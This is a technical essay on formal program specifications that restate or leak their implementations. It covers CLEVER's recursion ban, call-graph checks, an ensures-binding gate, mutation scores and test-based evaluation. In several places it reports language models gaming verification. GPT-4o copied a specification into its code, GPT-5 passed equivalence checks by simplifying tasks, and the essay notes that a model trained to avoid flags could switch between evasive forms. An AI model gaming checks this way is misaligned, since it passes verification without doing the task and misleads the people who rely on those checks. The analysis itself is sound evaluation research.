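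In *VeriEquivBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote specifications for problems from the programming site LeetCode. The instructions allowed only first-order logic and prohibited definitions that use recursion or dynamic programming, a technique that builds an answer from a table of smaller answers. The specifications were meant to describe the required properties without revealing an implementation.

Such a ban is no obstacle for the counting task, where the specification can use the size of a set. Sums are harder to specify. For non-negative elements, an author could count the pairs (i, k) where k is an integer and `0 <= k < a[i]`. The number of pairs equals the sum, though few readers would see this at once. An author could also state that a sequence of partial sums exists in which each entry adds the next element, but this is a dynamic-programming table, which the ban also excludes. *CLEVER* likewise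 treats a Fibonacci specification built on such a table as leaking the implementation.

### What the bans cost

*CLEVER*'s annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 reviewing it, or about 107 hours for 161 problems. Some complex non-computable specifications took more than an hour each. The paper doesn't report times for computable specifications of the same tasks, so it is unknown how much of this work was due to the rule. The rule excluded few tasks. Of the three HumanEval problems missing from the benchmark, two depend on features of Python's type system, and the third is the MD5 checksum, whose requirement is itself an algorithm.

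A larger concern is whether the resulting specifications are correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited *CLEVER* with three AI agent systems and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted all of the findings. The paper observes that the specifications tend to require too little. It also cites an earlier check by property-based testing, which flagged 18 entries, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak.

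The audit covers errors of every kind, and there is no computable version of the benchmark for comparison, so the count does not show how many errors the rule caused. But some of the rewriting is difficult. For a task that evaluates arithmetic expressions, the *CLEVER* paper replaces an ordinary evaluator with three inductive relations, which use rules to define the valid pairs of expression and value. As printed, the first relation allows an expression to be split at any operator, regardless of precedence, so the paper's own example, 2 + 3 * 4 − 5, can have the value 15 as well as the correct value, 9.

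In *VeriEquivBench*, the model produced specifications without syntax errors for 90.1% of the LeetCode problems, after up to ten rounds of correction. But only 7.14% of the problems ended up with what Zeng and colleagues count as a ground-truth specification, which requires an automatic proof that the specification and the code describe the same behaviour. That proof can fail even when the specification is good. For a second set of newly invented problems the figure was 7.87%, and the two sets together yielded 161 ground-truth specifications. Zeng and colleagues do not attribute the low yield to the ban, and they did not run the same process without it.

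In one problem from the same benchmark, the task is to find the minimum number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The code adds up the rungs needed in each gap, but the verified postcondition guarantees only that the result is not negative. *DafnyCert* proves that this postcondition is weak by replacing the whole method with `result := 0`, which still verifies. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

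A complete specification could use a recursive sum over the gaps, which would follow the loop closely. It could instead state that some set of `result` new rungs makes every step short enough and that no smaller set does. This declarative version is closer to the requirement and needs no recursive sum, but proving it requires showing that the loop's total is a minimum. *DafnyCert* does not examine whether the ban influenced the weak postcondition.

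Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They wrote two versions of the specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. One version allowed recursive functions that Rocq can evaluate, and the other prohibited them. When allowed to use such functions, the human writers did so in 39.6% of their specifications, and the three strongest language models did so in 33.6% to 43.9% of theirs.

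The version without recursive functions was longer and less readable, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded less often at proofs about it. Yang and colleagues call the rule in *CLEVER* overly restrictive for judging specifications, although they recognise that it serves a purpose when a model must also write the code. Their experiment may exaggerate the difference in proof difficulty because the proofs concerned individual test cases, where Rocq can evaluate a recursive function but the model has to construct a derivation for an inductive relation. A proof about all inputs could not rely on evaluation in this way.

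### Recovering the program from a relation

With shorter names, the inductive relation that specifies Fibonacci numbers in *CLEVER* is:

```lean
inductive FibRel : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : FibRel 0 0
  | one  : FibRel 1 1
  | next {n x y : Nat} :
      FibRel n x → FibRel (n + 1) y → FibRel (n + 2) (x + y)
```

The last rule says that if x is the Fibonacci number at position n and y is the one at n + 1, then x + y is the one at n + 2. Lean cannot run this definition because it produces a proposition, not a number. Writing out the recursive program nevertheless bears out the objection by Gloeckle and colleagues that it is easy to recover:

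```lean
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | 1 => 1
  | n + 2 => fib n + fib (n + 1)
```

An inductive relation can be converted into a program by turning each rule into a case and each condition in a rule into a recursive call. This works whenever exactly one rule applies to each input and that rule's conditions concern smaller inputs. The paper's method for non-computable specifications rewrites a known computable definition as an inductive relation, so for simple functions the relation will often still encode the program.

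Recovering a program is harder when a relation leaves a choice open. In the arithmetic task, an expression has a value under the relation if some way of splitting it produces that value. The relation does not specify where to split, so a program has to determine the split point.

The ban does even less to prevent restating. The buggy `CountLoop` can be rewritten as an inductive relation with three rules: one for zero passes, one for a pass where `a[i] <= t` holds, and one for a pass where it doesn't. This relation is non-computable, yet for [1, 3, 5] with threshold 3 it still requires the wrong answer, 2. Neither matching rule would detect the restatement either, unless the tool treated each rule of the relation as a case of a recursive function.

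### Requirements that are recurrences

In some tasks the recursion comes from the requirement itself. The HumanEval problem `fib4` defines a sequence that begins 0, 0, 2, 0, with every later number the sum of the previous four. The function must be efficient and must not use recursion, so the code has to be a loop even though the natural specification is recursive. A ban on recursive specifications would force the author to disguise the definition given in the problem.

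Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) work through a similar problem, `fibfib`, in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. Each number in the sequence is the sum of the previous three. They write the recurrence as a recursive Dafny function and require an imperative method to return the same value. The specification is useful because the code is easy to get wrong. A language model asked directly for Python kept the last three numbers in a list and returned the first instead of the last, so for n = 5 its code gives 1 when the right answer is 4.

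The copied-loop rule does not flag this specification. A fast loop for `fibfib` updates three numbers on each iteration, so its translation has several parameters and a single recursive call, whereas the specification has one parameter and three recursive calls. The control-flow rule does flag it, because both the function and the loop treat 0, 1 and 2 separately and n limits both the recursion and the number of iterations. If the code is a naive recursive program, as it might be in Lean, there is no loop to translate, and the specification and the code will be almost identical in any direct comparison.

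A reviewer who has the requirement can settle such a case by comparing the specification with the requirement line by line. In a demonstration, Li and colleagues mistyped n − 3 as n − 4 in the request for `fibfib`. The value for 3 would then have depended on a value for −1, so the model added a base case for 3. The user noticed the extra case in the plain-language summary of the specification and corrected the request. Here the comparison caught an error that came from the requirement rather than the code.

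The recursion in a specification and its code can also match because both work on the same data. A list is either empty or has a first element followed by a shorter list, and functions over lists commonly have a case for each. In *BRIDGE*, a method for prompting language models to write Lean code, specifications and proofs, George, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) note that a specification for a recursive function can often follow the way the code breaks the problem down. A specification for an imperative loop usually has to relate the initial state, the state during the loop and the final state.

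The control-flow rule would therefore flag many specifications of ordinary functional programs, especially in Lean, though not all of these would be false positives. George and colleagues often have the model write the code first and then use it as a reference for the specification, and they acknowledge that the results may be "overly shaped by the implementation." When a specification written this way has the same recursion as its code, the data may explain the match, or the model may have copied the recursion from the code.

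## Postconditions that call the implementation

The two matching rules check for code copied into the specification, but a specification can also depend on its code by calling it. A tool can detect these calls exactly, because it only has to trace which functions call which. Whether a call is a fault depends on how the specification uses it.

### Searching the call graph

A *call graph* has a node for each function and an arrow from f to g whenever the definition of f calls g. The call-graph rule starts from every function named in the postcondition and follows the arrows. It flags the specification if any path leads to the code being verified. A tool has to follow the arrows because one intermediate definition is enough to hide a call, as in this Lean version of the counting task with the `<=` bug:

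```lean
def countBelow (a : List Int) (t : Int) : Nat :=
  (a.filter (fun x => x ≤ t)).length

def expected (a : List Int) (t : Int) : Nat :=
  countBelow a t

theorem correct (a : List Int) (t : Int) :
    countBelow a t = expected a t := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, tells Lean to unfold the definitions and check that both sides are the same. The check succeeds even though both sides equal 2 on [1, 3, 5] with threshold 3, which is wrong. The theorem would hold for any other definition of `countBelow` too. A reader who looks only at the right-hand side sees `expected` and not the implementation, but `expected` calls `countBelow` directly.

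### What each language permits

According to the Dafny manual, neither specifications nor functions can call methods, so a method's postcondition cannot call that method, even indirectly through functions.

The postcondition of a Dafny function, however, normally refers to the function's result by calling the function. For example, the factorial function in the Dafny manual has the postcondition `1 <= Factorial(n)`. If the signature names the result `f`, the equivalent postcondition is `1 <= f`.

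A plain search would flag the first form and not the second. It would also flag a more informative example in Dafny's *Termination*, a tutorial page where the predicate `even` has the postcondition `even(n) <==> n % 2 == 0`. The body of `even` computes parity by counting down to zero, alternating with the predicate `odd`. The postcondition describes the same property independently, using the remainder on division by 2. To avoid this false positive, a tool can replace every call of the function on its own unchanged parameters with a variable, `result`. The postcondition then becomes `result <==> n % 2 == 0`, which contains no calls.

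According to the *Rust subset* page of its guide, Verus allows a specification to call an executable function only if the function is marked `when_used_as_spec`. In a specification, the name of such a function refers to an associated spec function, which Verus can generate from the executable code. A specification can also refer to an executable function f by writing `call_ensures(f, args, output)`, which lets a proof conclude that f's declared postconditions hold. This kind of reference leads to f's contract rather than its body, so a tool should treat it separately.

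In Lean, a specification often takes the implementation as an argument. Each specification in *CLEVER* lists conditions, then requires the implementation to return a result that satisfies them. A search for the implementation's name would therefore flag all 161 specifications in the benchmark. The substitution used for `even` also works here. The tool treats the call to the implementation on the original input as `result`, then searches the remaining conditions for other calls to the implementation.

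### Counting the functions that satisfy a specification

Any remaining calls turn the specification into an equation whose unknown is the implementation. Leino (2016), in *Well-founded Functions and Extreme Predicates in Dafny*, discusses such equations in the general form f = F(f), where F builds a function from f. Such an equation can have no solution, one solution or many. Proving the implementation correct for all inputs means proving that it is one of the solutions, so the number of solutions shows how tightly the specification constrains it.

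If a postcondition only requires a function's result to equal a call to that same function on the same input, it reduces to f(n) = f(n). Every function satisfies this equation, so the specification doesn't constrain the implementation. The theorem about `countBelow` and `expected` is an example.

A call on a smaller input can be far more informative. With shorter names, one of the two Fibonacci specifications that *CLEVER* contrasts is:

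```lean
def FibSpec (impl : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ r, impl n = r ∧
    match n with
    | 0 => r = 0
    | 1 => r = 1
    | k + 2 => r = impl k + impl (k + 1)
```

The last line calls the implementation twice, and the call-graph rule flags it even after the substitution. Yet only one function satisfies `FibSpec` at every n. Write fib(n) for the true Fibonacci numbers and suppose `impl` satisfies the specification everywhere. The proof that the two agree is by induction:

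- At 0 and 1, the specification gives `impl 0 = 0` and `impl 1 = 1`, which are the values of fib.
- Suppose `impl` agrees with fib at k and at k + 1. The specification at k + 2 gives `impl (k + 2) = impl k + impl (k + 1)`, which is fib(k) + fib(k + 1), or fib(k + 2).

So `impl` equals fib at every input. This argument depends on the base cases. Without the one for n = 1, the function that always returns 0 would satisfy the specification.

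The theorem must also cover all inputs. Suppose an implementation is correct up to n = 4, returns 6 instead of 5 at n = 5, and adds the two previous values after that. At n = 6 it returns 3 + 6 = 9 instead of 8, but the specification still holds because both sides are 9. The specification fails only at n = 5, where it requires 2 + 3 = 5. It therefore cannot be proved for every n, but a test that checks it only at n = 6 would pass.

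The *CLEVER* paper presents this specification as one that leaks the implementation. The leak comes from the recurrence, not the calls, since the inductive version has the same leak. The calls do not make the specification empty. Only one function satisfies the specification, but this does not show that the specification is independent of the code. If an author copied a recurrence with a wrong base case from the code, only the wrong function would satisfy the specification.

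The table-based Fibonacci specification, which the paper also treats as leaking, calls the implementation only to name the result, so the call-graph rule passes it. As printed, this specification is true for any result, because it joins three conditional statements, for n = 0, n = 1 and n ≥ 2, with "or" instead of "and". For any n, at least one of the three conditions is false, which makes that conditional statement true and therefore the whole specification true. The rule therefore passes an empty specification, although it flags the other example, which has content.

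### When the recursion does not get smaller

The induction works because every call is on a smaller input. More generally, Leino states that the equation has exactly one solution if the argument of each recursive call decreases in a *well-founded* order, meaning one with no infinite descending chain. For Fibonacci numbers, this requires checking that n − 2 and n − 1 are both non-negative and less than n whenever n is at least 2.

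Leino's example of a failure is an equation over the integers, negative ones included:

g(x) = (x = 0 or g(x − 2)).

An author might write this to specify a function that recognises the non-negative even numbers. It has four solutions:

- true for the non-negative even numbers only
- true for all even numbers
- true for the non-negative even numbers and all odd numbers
- true for every integer

The specification requires the same result for every odd number but doesn't determine whether that result is true or false, because the recursion from an odd number never reaches zero and so never ends. The same applies to the negative even numbers. A program that always returns true would satisfy this specification.

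Restricting x to natural numbers doesn't repair the specification in Lean, where natural-number subtraction stops at zero. Since 1 − 2 is 0, g(1) equals g(0), which is true, and by the same steps g is true everywhere. The equation now has a single, incorrect solution.

The call-graph rule could usefully be refined to check whether the arguments decrease. Dafny already checks this for recursive functions to prove that they terminate. In Lean, the specification takes the implementation as an ordinary parameter, so calling it there doesn't trigger such a check, and the tool would have to do its own.

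### Relations between calls

Some requirements relate the results of several calls, and a specification can hardly express them without calling the implementation. For example, sorting a sorted list should leave it unchanged, so a sorting function should satisfy `sort (sort x) = sort x`, a property called idempotence. Similarly, a decoder should recover whatever the encoder was given.

De Moura reports in *Lean* (2026) that a general-purpose AI system converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved a theorem of this second kind. The theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes. Its statement is little more than a call to the compressor and a call to the decompressor, so the call-graph rule flags it. The flag is a false positive, because users of a compression library rely on this property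 and a compressor that lost a byte would violate it.

Such properties still allow useless or wrong implementations. A compressor and a decompressor that both pass the data through unchanged satisfy the round-trip property, even though nothing gets smaller. Two errors can also cancel out. For example, if both halves use the same wrong byte order, the theorem holds, but other programs that use the format can't read the output. Idempotence is even weaker, since a function that always returns the empty list is idempotent. These specifications are weak in the sense defined earlier but not empty, and an author can add further conditions.

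A worked example in the prompts for *CLEVER* shows how much a relation between calls can achieve in combination with other conditions. The task is to compute the absolute value of x. Among other things, the specification requires that:

- the implementation returns the same result for −x as for x
- if x is at least 0, the two results add up to 2x
- if x is at most 0, they add up to −2x

Since the two results are equal, each must be x in one case and −x in the other. The specification fixes the function completely, although the inputs do not get smaller, since repeating the step from x to −x leads back to x. Decreasing arguments are thus sufficient to make a recurrence informative, but not necessary.

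The prompt describes the absolute value specification as not revealing the implementation. Both it and the Fibonacci specification call the implementation, so the call cannot explain why only the Fibonacci one leaks. The Fibonacci recurrence can be read directly as a program, whereas a model has to do some algebra to get a program from the conditions on absolute value.

### Helpers that the body also returns

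Dafny's ban on method calls does not prevent a different kind of circularity. Suppose an author removes the word `ghost` from `CountLoop`, so that it can run, and writes:

```dafny
method CountBelow(a: seq<int>, t: int) returns (c: nat)
  ensures c == CountLoop(a, t, |a|)
{
  c := CountLoop(a, t, |a|);
}
```

Dafny verifies the method without any invariant because it only has to prove that the method returns what it has just computed. This would be true even if `CountLoop` contained the `<=` bug. Tan's farm-area solution has the same form, since a model returned a helper from the specification it was given.

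The call-graph rule as stated does not flag this method, because `CountLoop` never calls `CountBelow`, directly or indirectly. The rule should also flag a postcondition that equates the result with a call that the body returns. Flagging every function that the body and the postcondition share would flag many correct specifications, because they and their implementations both use a maximum function or a conversion between types.

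Even with the narrower condition, the helper may have a justification of its own. The author could prove this lemma:

```dafny
lemma CountIsSetSize(a: seq<int>, t: int)
  ensures CountLoop(a, t, |a|) ==
    |set i | 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] < t|
```

With the lemma, the method's postcondition is as informative as the declarative one, and verification would catch the bug because the lemma would be false. A helper may also come from a library where it has already been proved correct, or it may be the definition given in the requirement, as with a recurrence for Fibonacci numbers.

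A tool that only follows dependencies outward from a postcondition will not find a lemma about the helper function it calls, because the lemma depends on the helper. The tool would also have to search backwards from the helper for proved statements that relate it to something defined independently of the helper. If the helper's own postconditions state such a relationship, the search is easier because the justification is next to the definition.

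Dafny's function-by-method needs different treatment. In the Dafny manual's example, a loop over two variables implements the recursive function `Fib`, and Dafny adds the postcondition that the loop returns `Fib(n)`. When other executable code calls `Fib`, the compiler redirects the call to the loop. A call graph of the compiled program would therefore show the postcondition calling the implementation, and the rule would flag every function-by-method.

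For the verifier, however, `Fib` in the postcondition means the recurrence. The proof needs the invariant that the two variables hold `Fib(i)` and `Fib(i + 1)`, and would fail if the loop started with the wrong values. The tool must build its graph from the definitions the verifier uses.

### The ensures-binding gate

The call-graph rule treats a function named in a postcondition as a possible problem. Vempaty and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that the postcondition may have no connection to the specification at all. Their *ensures-binding gate* is the syntax-tree check mentioned earlier. For a method with postconditions E₁, ..., Eₙ and a specification file S, the gate accepts the method exactly when:

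n ≥ 1 and, for some i and some p in Preds(S), p is in Ids(Eᵢ).

Preds(S) is the set of functions and predicates declared in the specification file and any files it includes. Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names that the postcondition Eᵢ uses. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and doesn't involve the solver.

Vempaty and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a pipeline designed by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, then applied the gate to the Dafny code it produced. The tasks came from HumanEval and two other collections of Python problems. The last two columns of the table give shares of the samples that Dafny accepted.

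| Benchmark | Samples accepted by Dafny | With any postcondition | Passing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,625 of 1,640 | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,217 of 2,280 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9,731 of 10,550 | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The pass rates are low mostly because postconditions are missing. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had none. The example in the pipeline's prompt has none either. It consists of a method signature and a list of `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model reproduced that pattern. Vempaty and colleagues consider this a defect of reporting a single verification rate, not of the pipeline.

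The figures imply that between 64% and 78% of the samples with a postcondition failed the gate. Some of these may have had meaningful inline conditions such as `r == 2 * x`, which the gate also rejects. The results don't show how many, and Vempaty and colleagues do not claim that inline postconditions are weaker.

The same caution applies to an audit of their own pipeline, VCG, in which separate model-driven agents write the specifications and the code. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the gate. Nobody independently judged whether those components' specifications were inadequate, and according to the paper, validating the estimate would require the original records and the number of components sampled. So neither this figure nor the results in the table measure the gate's precision.

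VCG now rejects components that fail the gate, and all 18,008 of the verified components in the study pass. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) in one set of Rust tasks and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from the tests themselves, but a postcondition can also name a predicate that requires too little. In the paper's example, the predicate for a maximum-finding task, `MaxCorrect`, accepts any non-negative result, so a method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes both Dafny and the gate.

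The gate also accepts a call to `CountLoop` if that function is in the specification file. It does not check the comparison inside `CountLoop`, so the version with the bug passes too. The next table compares the gate with two of the restatement signals on the counting task. The call-graph column includes the extension to helpers that the body returns.

| Postcondition of `CountBelow` | Gate | Call-graph rule | Copied-loop rule |
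|---|---|---|---|
| none | rejects | does not flag | does not flag |
| size of a set, written inline | rejects | does not flag | does not flag |
| size of a set, inside a predicate in the specification file | accepts | does not flag | does not flag |
| `CountLoop`, with a loop in the body | accepts | does not flag | flags |
| `CountLoop`, with the same call in the body | accepts | flags | does not flag |

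The two set-based postconditions have the same meaning, and the gate treats them differently only because one has a name. The two uses of `CountLoop` both satisfy the gate, and each avoids one of the restatement signals. An author, or a model trained to avoid flags, can easily switch between them. Replacing a shared helper with a second copy under another name removes the call, and then only comparing the two definitions can reveal the connection.

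## What proofs and behaviour tests can reveal

Lean can compare two definitions while checking a proof, as it did with `rfl` for the `countBelow` theorem. If an author copies a short helper function and renames the copy, `rfl` still succeeds because Lean unfolds both definitions. One of the rewrites that lowered the similarity scores also makes no difference here, since Lean defines `threshold > n` as `n < threshold`. A proof that needs only unfolding can therefore be a sign that the specification and the code may be the same expression.

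### Proofs that only unfold definitions

The standard example is the palindrome task in *CLEVER*, where GPT-4o copied the computable specification into its code. After unfolding the specification, the proof only names the result and calls `simp`, a tactic that simplifies a goal using definitions and known equations. The proof uses no fact about palindromes or sums, and it would also work if the specification and the code both contained some other condition on the list.

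For the version with four implications, GPT-4o wrote different code, which tests whether the list equals its reverse. The proof had to connect two definitions of a palindrome, and Lean rejected the model's attempt. The contrast therefore comes partly from the change of code. If the model had returned the copied expression again, all four implications would have followed by elementary logic. The specification came first in both cases, which makes this an example of leakage. The proof would look the same if the specification had been copied from the code.

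*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Lean4Commit0, a Lean benchmark with tasks taken from 108 open-source libraries. A language model reviews each specification and gives it up to five points. The specification should not be provable by `rfl` or by `decide`, which settles a statement by computation. It should not be a tautology or a duplicate, and it should depend on the functions that the task asks for. These rules can catch statements that are true of any implementation, but they are poorly suited to catching specifications that restate their code, because the Lean functions in a task have no bodies yet. An equation between a function and a fold becomes provable by `rfl` only when someone writes that fold as the function's body.

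Even duplicate theorems can get through. One task models the settings of Fabric, a Python library for running commands on remote machines. Its first theorem states that after a program sets a key to a value, at any level of precedence, looking up the key returns that value. Its second states that a value set at a higher level replaces one set just before at a lower level. As printed, the second theorem is a special case of the first, so applying the first once proves it. An implementation that ignores levels satisfies both. The one-line proof reveals that the specification is redundant and weak, even though it isn't copied from code.

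### Stronger automation, more trivial proofs

Whether a proof counts as trivial depends on the tools. Suppose the requirement is to return twice the input:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_copy (n : Nat) : double n = n + n := rfl

theorem double_spec (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The first theorem repeats the code, while the second takes its formula from the requirement. `rfl` cannot prove the second, because Lean cannot reduce `n + n` and `2 * n` to the same expression when `n` is unknown. The linear arithmetic tactic `omega` proves it immediately. A tool that treated any automatic proof as trivial would flag both theorems.

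As automation improves, more proofs of genuine specifications become trivial. If a prover could establish every true statement in one step, the detector would flag every program that meets its specification. A detector could avoid this by accepting only `rfl` as evidence, but it would then miss copies with small rewrites. For example, writing `1 + v` instead of `v + 1` in one of two matching folds can hide a copy, because Lean computes addition by recursion on the second number.

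Longer proofs are no easier to interpret. Li, Yang and colleagues verify two programs for the maximum of a non-empty list against the same declarative specification: the result is in the list, and no element exceeds it. One program compares the first element with the maximum of the rest, and its proof is an induction with the same cases as the program. The other uses a fold, and its proof needs an extra lemma about folds that start from an arbitrary value. Since the specification doesn't change, the extra work comes entirely from the code.

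Dafny and Verus expose less of this signal than Lean. A Lean proof is a script that a reader or a tool can inspect, while the SMT solver behind Dafny and Verus normally reports only whether it succeeded. The solver is also strong enough to prove both statements about `double` without any help from the author, so the two files would look equally easy. Loop invariants don't separate the cases either, because a loop needs one even when the specification copies the loop. The remaining evidence is whether the proof needs extra assertions or lemmas, such as the one that the set-based counting postcondition needed and `CountLoop` did not.

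The same difference appears in a C program from *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the specification language ACSL and the verifier Frama-C. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus that starts as one cell and grows at each step by all the cells adjacent to its sides. The code returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote this formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count recursively and stated a lemma that the recursion equals the formula. The lemma is true, but its proof needs induction, and Frama-C could not find it.

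Across 500 correct programs and three models, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the attempts when the model was given only the code. The rate was 18.5% with both the requirement and the code, and 9.3% with the requirement and the function's signature. Keeping only the specifications that verify therefore tends to favour those written from the code.

### Why behaviour cannot identify a copy

Proof effort is at best an indirect sign that a specification restates its code. Testing what the specification accepts and rejects is a natural next step, but logic limits what such tests can show about restating specifications.

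Take a deterministic program that terminates on every valid input, and let f(x) be its output on x. A specification R that restates the program accepts an output y exactly when y = f(x). Now take a declarative specification D that the same program satisfies and that allows only one output for each valid input. Since the program satisfies D, that one output must be f(x). For every valid x and every y, then:

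R(x, y) ⇔ y = f(x) ⇔ D(x, y).

The two specifications accept exactly the same pairs of input and output, so any test whose result depends only on those pairs must give the same result for both. Each specification rules out a mutant g exactly when g(x) ≠ f(x) for some valid x. `CountLoop` and the set-based postcondition are equivalent in this way when both use `<`.

The argument holds even if the program is incorrect. If f contains a bug, R requires the bug, and so does any D that the program satisfies and that allows only one output.

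### Measures that reward restating

Mutation testing makes small changes to the code and measures the share of the resulting mutants that the verifier rejects. A specification that restates its code gets the highest possible score, because it excludes every change in behaviour. If an author copied the counting bug into the specification, one of the likely mutants is the corrected program, and rejecting it raises the score. Lean4Commit0 averages the mutation score and the review score to get a quality score, and sets the threshold at 80%. A specification that rejects every mutant therefore needs only three of the five review points to reach the threshold.

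In practice, a copy and its declarative equivalent can get different mutation scores, because the verifier also rejects a mutant when it fails to find a proof. A specification that is hard to prove may therefore score higher because the verifier rejects harmless mutants. *DafnyCert* shows that the score can be unreliable on difficult cases. Among 324 methods that the tool could score but not settle, 61 of the 72 with strong specifications scored below 100%, because some mutants behaved exactly like the original and so verified. In the same group, 21 weak specifications reached 100%.

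To prove that a specification is strong, *DafnyCert* generates a method that calls the original twice on the same input, and has Dafny check that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the postcondition at each call, so the proof succeeds only if the postcondition determines the output. The proof is immediate for a restating specification of the form y = f(x), since both results equal f(x). Other forms can need more help. For example, the specification of `addPairwise`, which adds neighbouring elements of a sequence, fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, but Dafny still needed a hint to conclude that two such sequences are equal. Of the 587 specifications in the dataset found to be strong, 72 needed extra proof text of this kind, including a recursive lemma in 59 cases.

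The paper states that a strong specification can still describe the wrong behaviour. It reports one in Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of methods that language models wrote for simple programming tasks. The specification determined a single output for each input, but not the output the task description required. Human annotators had labelled the specification weak, which was correct in relation to the task.

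The equivalence score of Zeng and colleagues has the same limitation. It requires a proof that the code satisfies the specification and a proof that any output satisfying the specification equals the code's output. The second proof fails for a method `Max(a, b)` whose postcondition is only that the result is at least `a`. But neither proof uses the requirement, so the second succeeds for an exact copy of the code, whatever the code does.

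Language models can pass an equivalence check by solving an easier problem. On the newly invented tasks in *VeriEquivBench*, GPT-5 produced mutually equivalent code and specifications for 2.65% of problems, given four attempts at each. This was the highest rate among three proprietary models. Zeng and colleagues report that these solutions often simplified the task and did not meet the user's requirement, but they do not say how many. A simpler program is easier to describe exactly, so optimising a model for the score can favour simpler programs.

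Their pipeline therefore also compares the specification with the requirement. Grok-4 translates the specification back into ordinary language, and Claude compares the translation with the original problem. For the tournament program that computed 2ⁿ⁻¹, the translation described counting the possible results in a fixed bracket, and Claude gave it 5 points out of 100 for agreement with the requirement. The low score is right, but the explanation printed with it discusses revenues at a ski resort, so either Claude or the paper seems to have mixed up two problems.

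### Tests from outside the code

Test cases can check a specification against the requirement without a model judge, as long as their expected outputs do not come from the code under examination. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests postconditions this way for 1,006 programming-contest problems in Verus. Its tool, Post2Exe, translates a postcondition into an executable Rust program and runs it on valid inputs paired with wrong outputs, all of which a complete postcondition should reject. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest. The process uncovered 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the answer [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

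The independence of these tests depends on a step before Post2Exe, when the online judges of LeetCode and Codeforces accepted each *VeriContest* program on their own hidden tests. This step matters because the correct outputs come from the verified program, and the wrong ones come from mutants of that program or from direct changes to its outputs. If the program had a bug, the tests would have it too, and a postcondition that copied the bug would pass. A team that generated tests the same way from its own unchecked code would not have this protection.

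Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, get their tests from people. They use 581 problems from Codeforces, with its official tests and its "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devised to break one another's programs. The evaluator makes each Verus specification executable and runs four checks:

- the precondition accepts valid inputs
- the precondition rejects invalid inputs
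- the postcondition accepts correct outputs
- the postcondition rejects wrong outputs

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while the other proprietary models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. A model judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The models wrote these specifications from the problem description, without an implementation to copy, so the failures come from misreading or omission. The same evaluation would also work for specifications written from code, and it would catch a copied bug whenever a test covered it. To catch the counting bug, a test would need an array with an element equal to the threshold.

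A specification copied from correct code passes every test that its declarative equivalent passes, because the two are equivalent. Agarwal and colleagues define a faithful specification as one that accepts exactly the same input-output pairs as the informal problem, so a recursive copy of a correct loop is faithful by their definition. Xie and colleagues, however, want to exclude specifications that contain unnecessary constraints from a particular implementation, and they rely on expert reviewers to find them.

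There is an exception when the requirement allows several answers. Suppose a search may return any position of the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. Code that scans from the left returns position 1, and a postcondition copied from it accepts only 1. A test that supplies position 3 as a correct answer shows that the postcondition is too strict. The third check in the list above can detect this only if the tests include an answer the code would not give. The positive tests in *VeriContest* cannot detect it, because they contain only the reference program's outputs.

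### Specifications written for faulty code

In the ACSL study, Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the code is wrong. They collected 500 correct programs and 903 that gave wrong answers, all written by people for 500 contest problems. They rewrote each program so that a function took the input as arguments and returned the output, and checked that its results on the available tests stayed the same. They then gave a language model the problem description and a faulty program, without saying that it was faulty, and asked for a specification to check the program against the requirement. A specification that follows the requirement should make verification fail.

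| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactically valid | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Verification failed | 407 | 694 | 444 |
| Verification passed, labelled misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Verification passed, labelled weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

A "misled" specification follows the faulty code, and a "weak" one requires too little to expose the fault. Programs known to be wrong passed verification against 185 of the 1,730 valid specifications (10.7%), and 111 of those 185 (6.4% of the valid ones) were labelled misled. Failed verification did not guarantee a good specification either. The researchers classified only 676 specifications as consistent with the requirement, about a quarter of the 2,709 attempts.

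The total of 185 is more reliable than its division into misled and weak specifications. To classify a specification that had passed, the researchers ran the faulty program on up to 40 tests with the specification active as a run-time check. Under the published criteria, a specification is weak if the check lets through at least 60% of the runs with wrong answers and stops at most 10% of the runs with right ones, and misled otherwise. But a postcondition that repeats the faulty code exactly would never stop that code, so it would count as weak under these criteria. A verified specification can stop the program only in less obvious ways, such as when its precondition excludes the test input.

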